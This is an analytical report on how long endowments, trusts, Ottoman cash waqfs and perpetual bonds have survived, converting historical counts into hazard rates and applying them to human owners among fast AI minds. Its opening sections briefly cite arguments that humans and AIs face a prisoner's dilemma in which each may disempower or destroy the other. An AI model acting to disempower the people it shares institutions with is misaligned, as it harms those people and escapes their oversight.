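# How long property claims, trusts and endowments have lasted, and what that implies for human owners among fast AI minds

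## What is being estimated, and the terms for it

People have long created property rights that they meant to last for ever. Founders endowed monasteries, mosques and colleges, families tied land to descendants not yet born, and governments sold bonds with no repayment date. Historians can trace how many of these rights kept paying and for how long, and with enough cases they can estimate a yearly rate of loss. An owner, or someone designing rules for an economy that includes AI, can use that rate to estimate the chance that a property right will still pay its holder, or the holder's successors, after 100 or 1,000 years.

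The longer horizon matters to writers on artificial intelligence because human owners may live alongside fast minds, meaning AI systems or brain emulations that think many times faster than humans. An emulation, or em, is a software copy of a particular human brain. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson calls an em that runs at 1,000 times human speed a kilo-em. Subjective time is time as the mind experiences it, so a kilo-em lives through 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year, each lasting a little under nine hours. Hanson imagines humans as something like retirees who share financial, legal and political institutions with the ems. His colleague Bryan Caplan (2016) objects that a small risk of conflict in each em generation adds up to a very high risk in each human generation.

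Owners could have more at stake than they do today. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that once machines can fully replace labour, almost everything will eventually belong to those who were richest at the transition, or to their heirs, unless states redistribute heavily. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Dos Capital* that this argument depends on an unstated premise that private property claims will remain valid indefinitely and at any scale. A historical rate of loss is one way to test that premise.

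People who design rules have a different use for the number. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game-theoretic models to argue that current law leaves humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other. They propose giving AIs some of the private-law rights that corporations have, including the rights to make contracts and hold property. Guive adds in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs with property would have a reason to preserve the legal system, since anyone who helps make expropriation normal may be its next victim. But past landowners, churches and bondholders also lived among other people with property to protect, and how often they lost theirs gives some idea of how much protection the fear of being next provides.

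### The claims and their enforcers

In this report, a claim is any recognised right to an asset or its income. The main kinds of claim differ in what they give the holder and in who can enforce them.

A land title gives the right to hold, use and usually sell a piece of land. It depends on a register or deeds, the courts that interpret them, and ultimately the police or soldiers of whichever state controls the territory. The owner cannot move the land out of that state's reach. An endowment is a fund or estate whose income serves a stated purpose, such as a school or a hospital. Often no private person has both the legal standing and the motive to challenge misuse of the money, so enforcement falls to a public authority, such as an attorney general or charity regulator today, or a bishop or religious judge in earlier centuries. In a trust, a trustee holds legal title to property for the benefit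 of other people, and these beneficiaries can sue the trustee.

Shares and bonds are claims on an organisation. A shareholder owns a fraction of a company and receives dividends when the directors declare them, under company law that the courts apply. A bondholder is promised fixed payments and can sue a company that breaks the promise. But a government that breaks it also makes the law and runs the courts, so the bondholder has to rely largely on that government's wish to borrow again.

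Lawyers call many of these claims perpetual, which usually means only that the governing document sets no end date, not that the payments are guaranteed to continue forever. Britain's undated government bonds show the difference. According to the UK's Debt Management Office, the government issued the 4% Consolidated Loan in 1927, had an option to redeem it from 1957, and set repayment for February 2015. The terms of three other stocks did not allow redemption at all. The background note to the *Finance Act 2015* explains that nineteenth-century legislation provided a way to redeem them, but that its conditions could no longer be met for two of the three, so Parliament would make new provision for all three. The government's announcement, *Repayment of £2.6 billion historical debt to be completed by government* (2015), set 5 July 2015 for redeeming its last four undated bonds at par. Holders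 received the face value, so this was not confiscation, but investors who had counted on interest forever got a single payment instead, because Parliament was free to change the terms.

### The arithmetic of survival

The survival rate is the share of a set of claims that still exist after a stated time. If a register from 1500 lists 1,000 endowments and 500 of them were still paying out in 1600, the survival rate is 50% over 100 years. That figure is not directly comparable with a survival rate measured over 60 or 240 years.

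The hazard rate removes this difficulty. It is the chance that the holder of a claim that still exists will lose it in the next year (or another stated unit of time). The rate for 1550 therefore excludes an endowment that had vanished by 1520. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, includes the same condition in its definition for machines, which is the probability of failure within a short interval, given no earlier failure, divided by the length of the interval.

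If the hazard rate h is constant, every year removes the same fraction of whatever remains, and the survival rate S after t years is

S = e^(−ht)

where e is about 2.718. Solving for h gives the formula that turns a historical count into a rate:

h = −ln(S) / t

The half-life is the time after which half of a set of claims has gone. Setting S to one half gives a half-life of 0.693/h. Reliability engineers use the same equations for component lifetimes. *Exponential*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, lists them with the mean lifetime, 1/h.

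For the invented endowments, h = 0.693/100 = 0.00693, or 0.69% a year. After 200 years the survival rate is 25%, because half of the endowments that survive the first century are lost in the second. Dividing the 50% loss by 100 years would give 0.5% a year, which is too low because it spreads the losses over all 1,000 original endowments instead of the shrinking number that remained. The mean lifetime is 144 years, well above the half-life of 100, because a minority of endowments last a very long time and pull the average up.

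| Hazard rate per year | Half-life | Survival over 100 years | Over 200 years | Over 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 years | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 0.5% | 139 years | 61% | 37% | 8% |
| 0.69% | 100 years | 50% | 25% | 3% |
| 1% | 69 years | 37% | 14% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 35 years | 14% | 2% | under 0.01% |

Doubling the hazard rate squares the fraction of claims that survive a given period. Over a century, 61% of claims survive at a hazard rate of 0.5% a year and 37% at 1%, a difference an owner might accept. Over five centuries, about one claim in 12 survives at the lower rate and one in 150 at the higher. Historical records rarely fix a rate to within a factor of two, so long projections are quite uncertain even before AI is considered.

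Strictly, h is a rate at an instant, so the chance of loss within a full year is 1 − e^(−h). The difference is negligible when h is 0.693% a year, which gives a chance of 0.691%, but large when h is 50% a year, which gives 39%. Changing to a faster clock can produce rates that high.

All of this assumes a constant rate. NIST recommends the exponential model for the long flat stretch in the middle of a component's life, when neither early failures nor wear-out is a concern, and notes that a series of short constant stretches can approximate any other pattern. That approximation is more useful for property, because the danger comes in bursts. Suppose a century has 90 quiet years at 0.2% a year and one revolutionary decade at 5% a year. The hazards add up to 0.18 + 0.50 = 0.68, so survival over the century is e^(−0.68), or 51%, almost the same as at a steady 0.69% a year. The average rate is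 useful to someone who can't tell which kind of decade is coming, but it misleads someone who can see the revolution approaching and faces a risk seven times the average. Survival also departs from the exponential curve when a set mixes sturdy claims with fragile ones.

### Four ways to lose

Expropriation is the taking of property by a state or another stronger party without full payment. It includes both the confiscation of a whole estate and milder measures. For example, Dickens notes in *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate*, an essay on how fast donors should spend, that the US government once made its citizens sell their gold at below-market rates. Seizures are the easiest losses to count because they tend to leave a decree and a date.

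Inflation can make a claim nearly worthless while leaving it legally intact. If prices rise at 3% a year, a bond's fixed payment of £100 a year buys half as much after about 23 years and roughly a twentieth as much after a century. Hyperinflation does the same damage much faster, but the damage depends at least as much on the kind of claim as on the country. As Dickens notes, hyperinflation ruins cash and bonds but may leave shares, gold and real estate relatively unharmed, so even Germany after the First World War or Zimbabwe in 2008 would not have wiped out a widely diversified investor.

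The people in charge of an asset can also lose it. Trustees make bad investments, officials steal, and heirs spend the money. Trammell and Patel count periodic splurges among the important limits on how long family fortunes have lasted. Managers may also preserve an endowment but let its use drift. Purpose drift is the gradual use of an endowment for ends its founder did not intend, and it is hard to date because no single year's decision need look like a breach. Dickens concedes that one often cannot tell whether an old institution ended because of outside forces or because its leaders lost focus. A reader's comment on the essay argues that many institutions, such as the Catholic church since the eleventh century, have lasted for centuries only by changing their values wholesale. If that is right, a founder who cares about the purpose should expect worse odds than the age of surviving institutions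 suggests, though the drift need not matter to a pensioner of the same foundation who cares only about receiving the stipend.

Dilution is the shrinking of an owner's share of total wealth while the legal claim stays intact. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, uses the industrial revolution as a model. Factories earned much higher returns than land and were far easier to multiply, so industrialists who began with much less capital soon overtook landowners in effective wealth. Beren expects new assets such as AI systems and computing power to do the same to today's owners. If an owner's wealth grows at 2% a year and the world's at 3%, the owner's share falls by about 1% a year and halves in roughly 70 years. The arithmetic is similar to that of a 1% hazard rate, but a hazard leaves some holders with everything and others with nothing, while dilution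 reduces the share of every holder with the same return by the same fraction.

How much dilution hurts depends on what the owner wants. Trammell and Patel distinguish caring about one's place in the distribution from caring about one's absolute budget. If an owner's share falls to a thousandth of its old size while the economy grows ten thousandfold, they can buy ten times as much of anything the economy can produce in quantity. But they will be outbid for whatever stays scarce, such as a particular beach, and may have little say in how the laws are written.

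A survival rate measures only whether a claim still exists. It reflects expropriation and outright ruin, but it reflects purpose drift only if someone has checked how the managers spent the income. It does not show inflation or dilution. Detecting those also requires a measure of value.

### The order of the work

The first step in the estimate is to choose past cases without favouring the claims that lasted, and to decide what counts as a loss. The second is to calculate a separate hazard rate for each kind of claim, because a farm, a religious endowment and a government bond fail for different reasons. The third is to project those rates over the horizon in question. The last is to decide whether the danger to a human owner builds up with calendar years or with the subjective years of the fast minds nearby.

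The last step is to judge whether a rate from human history applies to humans among AIs, since even a well-measured rate might not. Christiano, in *Machine intelligence and capital*, thinks the distribution of wealth 1,000 years ago has had a small, or at least unpredictable, effect on today's world, which is roughly what one would expect if claims are lost at the rates in the table. He also thinks there is a good chance that AI will change this, so that whoever holds resources shortly after human-level AI arrives could shape the world for a very long time.

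## Choosing the cases and deciding what counts as a loss

A hazard rate depends heavily on which claims are counted. A list of institutions that still exist leaves out every failure. The safest list is one made when the claims were new, such as a register of foundations or a set of deeds, because whoever made it could not have known which claims would last.

Survivorship bias is the error of judging durability only from the cases that lasted, because the others left no trace. Few historians would count only living institutions, but many have to work from surviving archives, and an institution that still exists is much more likely to have kept its papers. Suppose founders in one province set up 1,000 endowments in 1600, and 250 of them still pay out in 1800. All 250 have kept their papers, but papers survive for only 75 of the 750 that closed. A historian who counted only endowments with surviving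 papers would find 325 and conclude that about 77% had lasted, when the true share was 25%.

| How the historian draws the sample | Endowments in the sample | Still paying in 1800 | Survival rate over 200 years | Hazard rate per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the register of 1600 | 1,000 | 250 | 25% | 0.69% | 100 years |
| From surviving papers | 325 | 250 | 77% | 0.13% | 528 years |
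| From endowments alive in 1800 | 250 | 250 | 100% | 0% | no limit |

The surviving papers make the endowments look about five times as durable as they were. Collecting papers from more provinces would not correct this overestimate if the same gap exists everywhere.

Founding deeds avoid most of this problem. Adıgüzel and Kuran (2024), in *Keeping while Giving*, used deeds from 1453 to 1923 to study waqfs, Islamic endowments that are in principle perpetual and whose income serves a purpose fixed by the founder. A deed shows that an endowment began and what it was for, but a historian has to trace the endowment in later records to find out how long it lasted.

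A census from a later date also works, as long as we count survival only from that date. If officials listed every endowment in 1750, one founded in 1550 should contribute years only from 1750 onwards. Its first 200 years aren't evidence of safety, because it could not have been on the list if it had failed in 1650.

The researcher also has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the rate for a new one. In a 2020 interview, Phil Trammell described a cursory look at institutions set up over the past thousand years (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris 2020, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to...*). Among those that explicitly aimed to last and had fairly well-defined values, he very tentatively put the combined rate of expropriation and drift from founding values at 0.5% a year. He left out family trusts, which he said had tended to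 do quite badly, because the large philanthropic funds he had in mind would not resemble them.

Narrowing the class like this is fair if someone could have applied the criterion on the day of the founding. Excluding family trusts meets that condition, but excluding badly managed institutions doesn't, because people tend to judge management by how things turned out. Trammell's figure has a more serious weakness. He picked the institutions that seemed relevant to him, centuries after most of the failures, and foundations that collapsed early are the least likely to come to mind. The true rate for his class may well be higher than 0.5%.

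### Endings that nobody recorded

Some endowments are still paying out when a study ends. Statisticians call these cases censored, because nobody knows whether or when they will fail. The usual remedy is to divide the number of losses by the total years of observation, added up across all the claims.

In a hypothetical example, a historian follows ten endowments from 1800 to 1900. Four fail, after 20, 50, 80 and 90 years, for a total of 240 endowment-years. The other six last the whole century and add 600. Four losses in 840 endowment-years give a hazard rate of 0.48% a year. Dropping the six survivors because their lifespans are unknown would raise the rate to 1.7% (4/240), and counting them as failures in 1900 would raise it to 1.2% (10/840).

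An endowment that disappears from the records can be treated in the same way, with its years counted up to the last entry, but only if the gap in the records is unrelated to the danger to the endowment. An accidental fire at the registry probably meets that condition, but a war does not, because the army that burned the registry may also have seized the land. It is also easy to count a surviving endowment as lost when it merges with another, changes its name or passes to a new ministry, because its old file ends although the income continues.

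When we don't know why records are missing, we can at best give a range for the survival rate. Suppose a register from 1500 lists 1,000 endowments, and we know that a century later 500 are still paying and 200 have closed, but the other 300 have left no record. The survival rate is 50% if all 300 closed and 80% if all 300 carried on, which gives an annual hazard rate between 0.69% and 0.22%.

### The dispute over failed perpetual charities

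The best-known argument about these rates began with a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach*. The post quoted Hanson on how easy it should be to help people in the distant future. He had calculated that a 2% annual return compounds to a googol, or 10^100, over 12,000 years, even after allowing for only a 1 in 1,000 chance that those people will exist or receive the money.

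The essayist Gwern Branwen objected in a comment on the post that no fund would last. He cited an estimate that 99% of businesses and organisations disappear within a century. Over the 120 centuries of Hanson's example, that gives a survival chance of 0.01^120, or 10^−240, which is too small for even a googol-fold return to offset. As evidence, he said that the Islamic world must once have had many scores of thousands of waqfs, and that very few survive. He added that the Greco-Roman world of 1,900 years ago was full of endowed temples, hospitals and other institutions, none of which is known to exist today.

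A mortality rate of 99% per century is much too high for endowments. It implies a hazard rate of 4.6% a year and a half-life of 15 years, which might describe ordinary businesses, most of which weren't designed to outlast their owners. Wiblin and colleagues discuss ScotsCare, a London charity for poor Scots that has lasted about 400 years. This one case isn't enough to estimate the true rate, but it rules out one as high as 99%. At that rate, a charity would have a one in 100 million chance of lasting 400 years, and London has never had nearly that many charities.

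The Greco-Roman evidence is better, though it is compatible with a wide range of failure rates. Suppose there were 10,000 such endowments and each had a 0.5% chance of failing each year, the same as Trammell's tentative figure. After 1,900 years, we would expect 0.75 survivors on average, so finding none would be unsurprising. A rate of 4.6% would also leave none. The complete disappearance of ancient endowments suggests a minimum rate of very roughly 0.4% a year, and even that assumes they failed independently of one another.

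Trammell disputes that assumption. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), he concludes that patient donors should usually invest most of their money rather than spend it now, so a high rate of loss would be a serious problem for his argument. In a passage that Gwern quotes, he imagines waves of expropriation, such as regional conquests, that arrive at random at an average rate of 0.5% a year. The chance that none arrives in 1,000 years is e^(−5), or 0.7%. If a billion-dollar waqf were split into a billion one-dollar waqfs, a single wave would close them all, and an observer who counted a billion failures and no survivors might conclude that the chance of lasting a millennium is below one in a billion.

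Gwern replied that nothing of the kind had happened. Real waqfs had separate managers, tasks and endowments, and if a billion of them all failed, that would be valid evidence about how durable waqfs are. He accepted that correlation would affect the confidence intervals, "but the percentage is what it is." Trammell answered that he had never meant that waqfs had actually split, only that any number of closures can be compatible with a fairly low annual hazard rate if the failures are correlated.

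Both have a point. Correlated loss is the loss of many claims at once from one cause, such as a conquest or a decree. Imagine a kingdom with 1,000 endowments and a hazard rate of 0.5% a year. If the endowments fail independently, about 607 will survive a century, and the number will nearly always be between 575 and 640. If the only danger is a confiscation that takes everything, there is a 61% chance that all 1,000 survive and a 39% chance that none do. Across many such kingdoms, an average of about 607 endowments survive in both cases, so Gwern is right that correlation does not bias the average.

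But a historian with only one kingdom to study will find 1,000 survivors or none, so the survival formula will give a hazard rate of either zero or infinity. Adding more endowments from the same kingdom doesn't change this, because the effective sample size is the number of independent waves.

Suppose the records show 400 closures in 80,000 endowment-years, a rate of 0.5% a year. If the closures were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.45% to 0.55%. If instead all 400 came from four confiscations, each of which closed 100 endowments, in kingdoms observed for a total of 800 years, the estimate would still be 0.5%, but the interval would run from 0.14% to 1.3%. About one endowment in four would last 1,000 years at the lowest rate in that range, but only a few in a million would at the highest.

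Even counting waves can overstate the evidence, because governments copy each other. According to *Waqf Crisis*, a Turkish law of 1926 provided for liquidating waqfs, and some reformers in the Egyptian parliament praised Turkey's reforms.

Neither side thinks a perpetual endowment is likely to last a millennium, since even Trammell's example fails more than 99% of the time. They disagree about whether the remaining chance is worth anything, which depends on what the money is for. A fund that grows by 2% a year for 1,000 years ends up about 400 million times its original size. A donor who cares about the average result should welcome a 0.7% chance of that. At 99% mortality per century, the chance falls to 10^−20 and the investment is worthless even to that donor. For a person who has to live on the income, a 0.7% chance is not much better than none.

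### Whether the founders meant them to last

Gwern and Trammell also disagree about how many of the failed philanthropies were meant to be permanent. As Gwern summarises it, one of Trammell's objections is that many may never have been. This can't apply to waqfs, which Trammell himself lists among the institutions intended to last. Gwern thinks it hardly applies to anything else either, because founders of temples and monasteries wanted them to be as close to eternal as possible, and donors often asked for a mass for their soul every year for ever. He adds that most of these institutions closed for some reason other than reaching a planned end date.

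That last argument matters most for the estimate. An endowment closed by decree in its 80th year was lost, whether its founder had hoped for 200 years or for eternity. But if the trustees spent the last of a fund in its 80th year because the founder had told them to, the fund should count as a censored case, with 80 years of observation and no failure. A historian who has the founding documents can usually tell the difference without guessing what a whole civilisation intended.

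Intentions matter more for predicting how a new fund will do. If founders who plan carefully for permanence get better results, a new fund with a good legal design might beat the historical rate. Gwern sees no sign that such a design exists. Trammell thinks there have been too few recent, deliberate attempts at very long trusts, such as Benjamin Franklin's, to support any compelling conclusion. On the evidence Gwern and Trammell cite, the historical rate is the safer starting point, and anyone who expects to beat it should be able to say what they will do differently from the many founders who also wanted permanence.

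### Three tests of loss

Suppose a merchant endows a home for twelve retired sailors in 1600. In 1700 the state takes half of the endowment's farmland. In 1800 the trustees get a court's permission to close the home and spend the income on a school, and in 1900 the original corporation still owns the rest of the land. Legally, the endowment has survived for 300 years, but an accountant would record a heavy loss after 100, and the merchant would probably say that it ended after 200.

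Real cases are just as hard to classify. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that medieval religious orders often began with serious vows of poverty and had palaces 200 years later. Reformers then broke away to restore the original rule, but the money stayed with the order they had left, so the purpose and the property both survived, but in different organizations. ScotsCare still exists and has kept its mission, yet Trammell finds it hard to know whether its founder cared about poor Scots in particular or simply saw them as an important problem of the time. If the founder's aim was to relieve the worst poverty in London, following the wording strictly could itself be a kind of drift from that aim.

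The founding document is the best available guide to what counts as a loss, and it sometimes contradicts what modern readers expect. Adıgüzel and Kuran point out that waqfs used only part of their income for social services. Payments to a founder's descendants may look like corruption even when the deed required them. Modern readers may also be too quick to forgive a change of purpose. Gwern argues in *The Narrowing Circle* that modern ethics has dropped almost every supernatural being from moral concern. Someone who doesn't believe that prayers help the dead may see it as progress when a fund for masses becomes a fund for scholarships, even though the founder would have considered it a broken promise.

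Repeated partial seizures can do nearly as much damage as outright confiscation. If a government takes 30% of an endowment's assets every 50 years and the rest merely holds its value, 24% is left after 200 years, the same as after a steady loss of 0.71% a year. A study that counted only total losses would record no loss for this endowment.

The choice of test can easily change the loss rate by a factor of two or three. The table shows an invented set of 100 endowments after 200 years. An endowment that no longer exists counts as lost under every test.

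| Test | When the endowment counts as lost | Survivors out of 100 | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | Nobody can enforce the claim any longer, or it pays nothing | 60 | 0.26% |
| Partial loss | At least half of the original assets or income has gone, after inflation | 40 | 0.46% |
| Purpose loss | Most of the income serves a purpose that the founder did not choose | 25 | 0.69% |

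The rest of this report uses these definitions of total, partial and purpose loss. The threshold of one half is arbitrary, so where the records give the size of a seizure, the size is more informative than the label. Purpose loss applies only to endowments and trusts, since private landowners are free to change how they use their land. Under the cy-près doctrine, a court can change a charity's purpose when trustees can no longer carry it out. The original purpose counts as surviving if the new use serves much the same people in much the same way.

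A change of owner is not a loss if the old owner agreed to it. A family that sells its land has exchanged one claim for another, and the title continues with the buyer. When a bond is repaid at face value, as Britain's undated stocks were in 2015, observation ends and no loss is counted. None of the three tests measures dilution. Hazard rates are for total loss unless another test is named.

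## Islamic endowments: a measured survival rate and the state takeovers

A single owner created a waqf by giving up a shop, a farm or a sum of money for a purpose written in a deed. According to Adıgüzel and Kuran, waqfs entered Islamic law around 750, when high officials who lived on land grants and feared losing the ruler's favour wanted somewhere safe to put their wealth. Founders could include themselves and their families among the beneficiaries, and successive caretakers ran the endowment under the deed's terms. The law treated a waqf's assets as sacred, so a ruler who seized them risked looking impious. Around 1800, waqfs owned between a quarter and a third of all real estate in many parts of the Middle East.

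Jurists disagreed about whether a founder could take back an endowment, or waqf. Abu Hanifa, whose school of law the Ottomans followed, allowed it unless a court had ruled against it. His pupil Abu Yusuf thought a waqf was irrevocable from the start, because the Prophet had lost his rights over the property he endowed, and neither he nor the first four caliphs had ever reversed such a gift. *Ottoman Cash Waqfs Revisited* (Cizakca 2010) describes how the Ottomans got round the disagreement with a staged lawsuit. In the city of Bursa in 1676, Mehmed Ali gave a trustee 50 grus, a silver coin, to pay for a yearly banquet for poor Muslims. He then asked for the money back and the trustee refused, presumably so that a court would settle the matter. The judge ruled that the waqf was irrevocable.

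### Whether money could last

Mehmed Ali had founded a cash waqf, one whose capital is money. The trustee lent the capital out, usually for a year and against security, and spent the return on the founder's purpose. Because Islamic law forbids interest, a borrower could hand over a house as if selling it and then rent it from the waqf until he repaid the loan, according to IslamicMarkets' *Cash Waqfs*, a summary of Cizakca's research. The rent was often exactly 10% of the sum borrowed. Cizakca checked the returns of 1,563 waqfs between 1667 and 1805 and found that all but four earned a steady 9% to 12%. In economic terms these returns were interest, although most Ottoman jurists did not classify them that way.

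In 1785, the trustee of one Bursa waqf lent 2,729 grus to 20 people and earned 257.5, according to the waqf's accounts. He spent 86.5 on salaries, candles, a religious recital and helping residents of the Orhan Gazi district with their taxes. He added the remaining 171 to the capital, which grew by about 6%.

Many jurists doubted that such a fund could be a proper waqf, because a waqf had to be perpetual and they considered land and buildings the safest way to ensure that. The Hanafi school already allowed some exceptions, such as the oxen on an endowed farm, and one early jurist, Zufer, had approved of endowing cash. In the sixteenth century, when cash waqfs had become very popular, the senior judge Civizade attacked them and Ebussuud, the empire's chief religious authority, defended them. Opponents expected the funds to collapse fairly quickly, while defenders thought they were as likely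 to survive as real estate. The argument lasted more than a century without being settled, and the state supported cash waqfs throughout.

### The count in Bursa

To test the jurists' predictions, Cizakca identified about 70 volumes of cash-waqf censuses from 1555 to 1823 in Bursa's court archives. He chose registers roughly 20 years apart, entered 2,688 records into a computer, and sorted them by district and date so that he could follow each waqf from one register to the next. This let him find some waqfs that had seemed to disappear. An earlier study of Istanbul had relied on three registers covering only 76 years, and a single missing volume could have made a working waqf look defunct.

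The 2,688 records came from 761 individual waqfs, of which 148, or 19%, had lasted more than a century. The survival formula turns this into a constant hazard rate:

h = −ln(148/761) / 100 = 0.0164

That is a loss rate of 1.6% a year, which gives a half-life of 42 years. The rate is about three times Trammell's tentative 0.5% for institutions designed to last. At a constant 1.6%, only about one waqf in 26 would survive two centuries.

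Cizakca's records end in 1823, so they cannot show whether a waqf founded after 1723 lasted 100 years. These later waqfs are censored cases, but they are counted as failures in the 19% figure, which makes the loss rate too high. If a third of the 761 waqfs were founded after 1723, the rate falls to 1.2% a year, and if half were, it falls to 0.94%.

Half is a plausible assumption. Cizakca reports lending rates for ten individual years between 1555 and 1823, none of them between 1693 and 1749. If he measured survival from the same registers, he could confirm a full century only for waqfs that existed by 1693. New cash waqfs may also have become more common after that. *A Temporal and Gender-Based Analysis on the Ottoman Cash Waqfs* (Altay and Bulut, 2024) collects surviving Balkan deeds, including 65 from the seventeenth century and 234 from the eighteenth.

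Clerks also often left out a waqf's district, so Cizakca had to drop many waqfs he could not place. He argues that including them would have raised the survival rate above 20%. This isn't certain, because dropping them would leave the rate unchanged if clerks omitted the district equally often for short-lived and long-lived waqfs. But if a clerk named the district in some years and omitted it in others, a surviving waqf would seem to start late or end early. The omissions therefore either make no difference or make the loss rate too high.

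Leaving out waqfs that appeared in only one register would have the opposite effect, since many of those probably failed young. Cizakca probably included them, although his description of the 761 as "repeatedly identified across several different years" could mean that he didn't. He uses repetition to explain why there are so many more records than waqfs, and the summary published by IslamicMarkets treats 761 as the total number of cash waqfs in eighteenth-century Bursa.

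Even if he did exclude waqfs recorded only once, the possible error is limited. The 761 waqfs would then each appear at least twice and account for at least 1,522 of the 2,688 records, leaving at most 1,166 waqfs recorded once. Counting all of those as failures would lower the survival rate to 7.7% and raise the hazard rate to 2.6% a year. Either way, the count may omit some early failures, because waqfs that opened and closed between two registers appear in neither.

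| Assumption about the Bursa count | Waqfs that could have reached 100 years | Survivors | Survival rate over 100 years | Hazard rate per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | 761 | 148 | 19% | 1.6% | 42 years |
| One third began too late | 507 | 148 | 29% | 1.2% | 56 years |
| Half began too late | 381 | 148 | 39% | 0.94% | 73 years |
| Cizakca left out 1,166 waqfs seen once | 1,927 | 148 | 7.7% | 2.6% | 27 years |

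Late foundations must have distorted the count somewhat, whereas waqfs seen only once may not have been excluded at all. The true rate is therefore probably below 1.6% a year, and a range of about 1% to 1.6% seems reasonable. At those rates, Civizade's side was too pessimistic about the first few decades, but most cash waqfs still fell far short of perpetuity.

### How the long-lived waqfs kept going

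Cizakca suspected that the survivors had added to their original capital. He examined 36 of the 148 and found that 29 had done so, by reinvesting profits or receiving money from other waqfs. But he did not report the same figure for waqfs that failed, so his results don't show whether survivors added capital more often. A fund that has existed for a century has also had more time to attract gifts, so long life may have caused some of the growth.

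Still, a waqf lost value if its capital never grew. Altay and Bulut cite research showing that the akçe, a small silver coin, fell from 0.6 grams of silver to 0.1 grams between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries. A waqf that kept lending the same number of akçe and spent its whole return would have lost five-sixths of its capital, measured in silver. Cizakca would count it as a survivor if it lasted a century, even though it would fail the partial-loss test.

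The founder's deed also capped the rate at which the trustee could lend. In the late seventeenth century, Bursa's cash waqfs earned about 11%, while borrowers in Istanbul paid between 18% and 25%. Cizakca argues that trustees exploited this gap by borrowing from the waqfs they managed and relending the money at higher rates. In 1785, a trustee named Ahmet Efendi borrowed 79 grus from four of the six waqfs in his care, more than the 50.5 grus they paid him in salary that year.

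The borrowing is well documented, but the profits are less certain. The registers list borrowers' names only from 1749, when the gap had almost closed. The market rate in Istanbul was 10% in 1748, and the average return in Bursa was 11.5% in 1749. Cizakca suggests that lending by trustees may have helped lower the market rate.

### More deeds, but no second count

More recent research has concentrated on how waqfs began. *Long-Term changes in the creation of new cash Waqfs in Istanbul* (Ozvar and Yıldırım, 2022) uses almost 4,500 deeds from 1550 to 1900. Altay's *Cash Waqf Formation in Sarajevo, 1526-1921* studies only new foundations because it is hard to establish how long cash waqfs survived. The Bursa count remains the best available measurement of survival, but it covers only one type of waqf in one city.

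The newer work suggests that later cash waqfs were much smaller. Altay and Bulut examined 972 deeds from 152 Balkan towns, dated between 1506 and 1921, and converted the founding capital into 1469 prices. Average founding capital fell from 247,100 akçe in the sixteenth century to 36,949 in the eighteenth and 2,035 in the early twentieth.

The figures describe a different group of founders in each century, so they don't show that existing waqfs lost 99% of their money. People with honorific titles created 32 of the 54 sixteenth-century waqfs, and one governor of Bosnia supplied about 40% of that century's total capital. Poorer founders became more common later. But average capital fell even among the smallest quarter of waqfs, from 1,414 akçe to 322, so the change in founders can't explain the whole decline. The price index covers only basic foods in Istanbul. In *An Analysis of Cash Waqf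 Institutions and Real Wages in Ottoman Rumelia* (2024), Altay and Bulut warn that such collections tend to underrepresent earlier waqfs. If the missing early waqfs were mostly small, the figures exaggerate the fall in the average.

A waqf with 322 akçe earning 10% had about 32 akçe a year to cover both its trustee and its purpose. Funds this small may well have failed faster than the Bursa waqfs, but nobody has measured whether they did.

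### Losing a building to its tenant

Cizakca knew of no survival study of waqfs that owned land and buildings. In a passage from his book, republished by IslamicMarkets as *Decline of the Ottoman Cash Waqfs*, he accepts that some waqfs founded by sultans have lasted for many centuries, but says the average matters more than a few famous cases. Ordinary waqfs faced fires, earthquakes and exhausted soil. They also had trouble raising rents, because artisans refused to pay more and the state supported them against eviction.

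A fire could leave a waqf with a ruined building and no income to repair it. After several large fires in Istanbul, an Ottoman law of 1611–12 authorised double-rent leases, although some historians trace the idea to the tenth century. A new tenant paid a lump sum roughly equal to the property's value, which the trustee used for rebuilding, and then a small annual rent. The lump sum was 30 to 112 times the annual rent. For a shop worth 1,000 grus, the waqf would have received about 1,000 grus at once and then between 9 and 33 a year.

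To attract tenants on these terms, trustees offered leases of up to 90 years, and tenants came to look like owners. They gained the right to sell or rent out their tenancy, and reforms in 1833 and 1867 let them leave it to their children and then to other relatives. In Egypt, 90-year leases produced something close to private property. The Turkish republic eventually let the occupant of a waqf property become its legal owner by making a payment.

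Cizakca could not estimate how much property waqfs lost in this way. The loss is also hard to date. Under the total-loss test, the waqf kept its claim until the occupant bought it out, but its economic stake had shrunk long before, probably when the lease began. The lease may have been the trustee's best option, since a burned-out shop earned nothing, but each emergency could deprive the waqf of most of a building for nearly a century.

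### The state takes the income

For a long time the Ottoman state helped waqfs. *Osmanli Donemi Vakiflarinin Ekonomik Boyutlari* (2024), from TÜSEV, a Turkish foundation for the non-profit sector, describes tax exemptions and direct financial support in the empire's classical period. But by the start of the nineteenth century, waqfs controlled a large part of the empire's land, and the treasury badly needed money.

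Sultan Abdülhamid I (reigned 1774–1789) began to bring the waqfs under central control, and Mahmud II went much further. In 1826, Mahmud destroyed the Janissaries, the infantry corps that had long limited the power of sultans. He then placed practically all endowments under a new ministry. Because much of the endowed land had originally belonged to the state, he could argue in law that these waqfs had never been fully valid and that he could revoke them.

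The government left the waqfs in existence and took their income. Their land yielded 44,000 kese (purses of coins) a year, which went to the treasury. At first the treasury returned this money to the waqfs to meet their needs. Later it called the payments "aid" and cut them to a quarter of their original level. In 1863 it extended the policy to cash waqfs, whose trustees had to hand over any return that the deed had not assigned to a particular service. A waqf that lost three-quarters of its income had failed the partial-loss test.

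The Turkish republic finished the process. In 1954, it transferred the capital of the remaining cash waqfs to a new Bank of Endowments. A government directorate held 55% of the shares, and waqfs that still had their own trustees held 20%. A 1967 law made those waqfs convert all their cash into bank shares, which IslamicMarkets describes as the end of any separate legal existence they had left.

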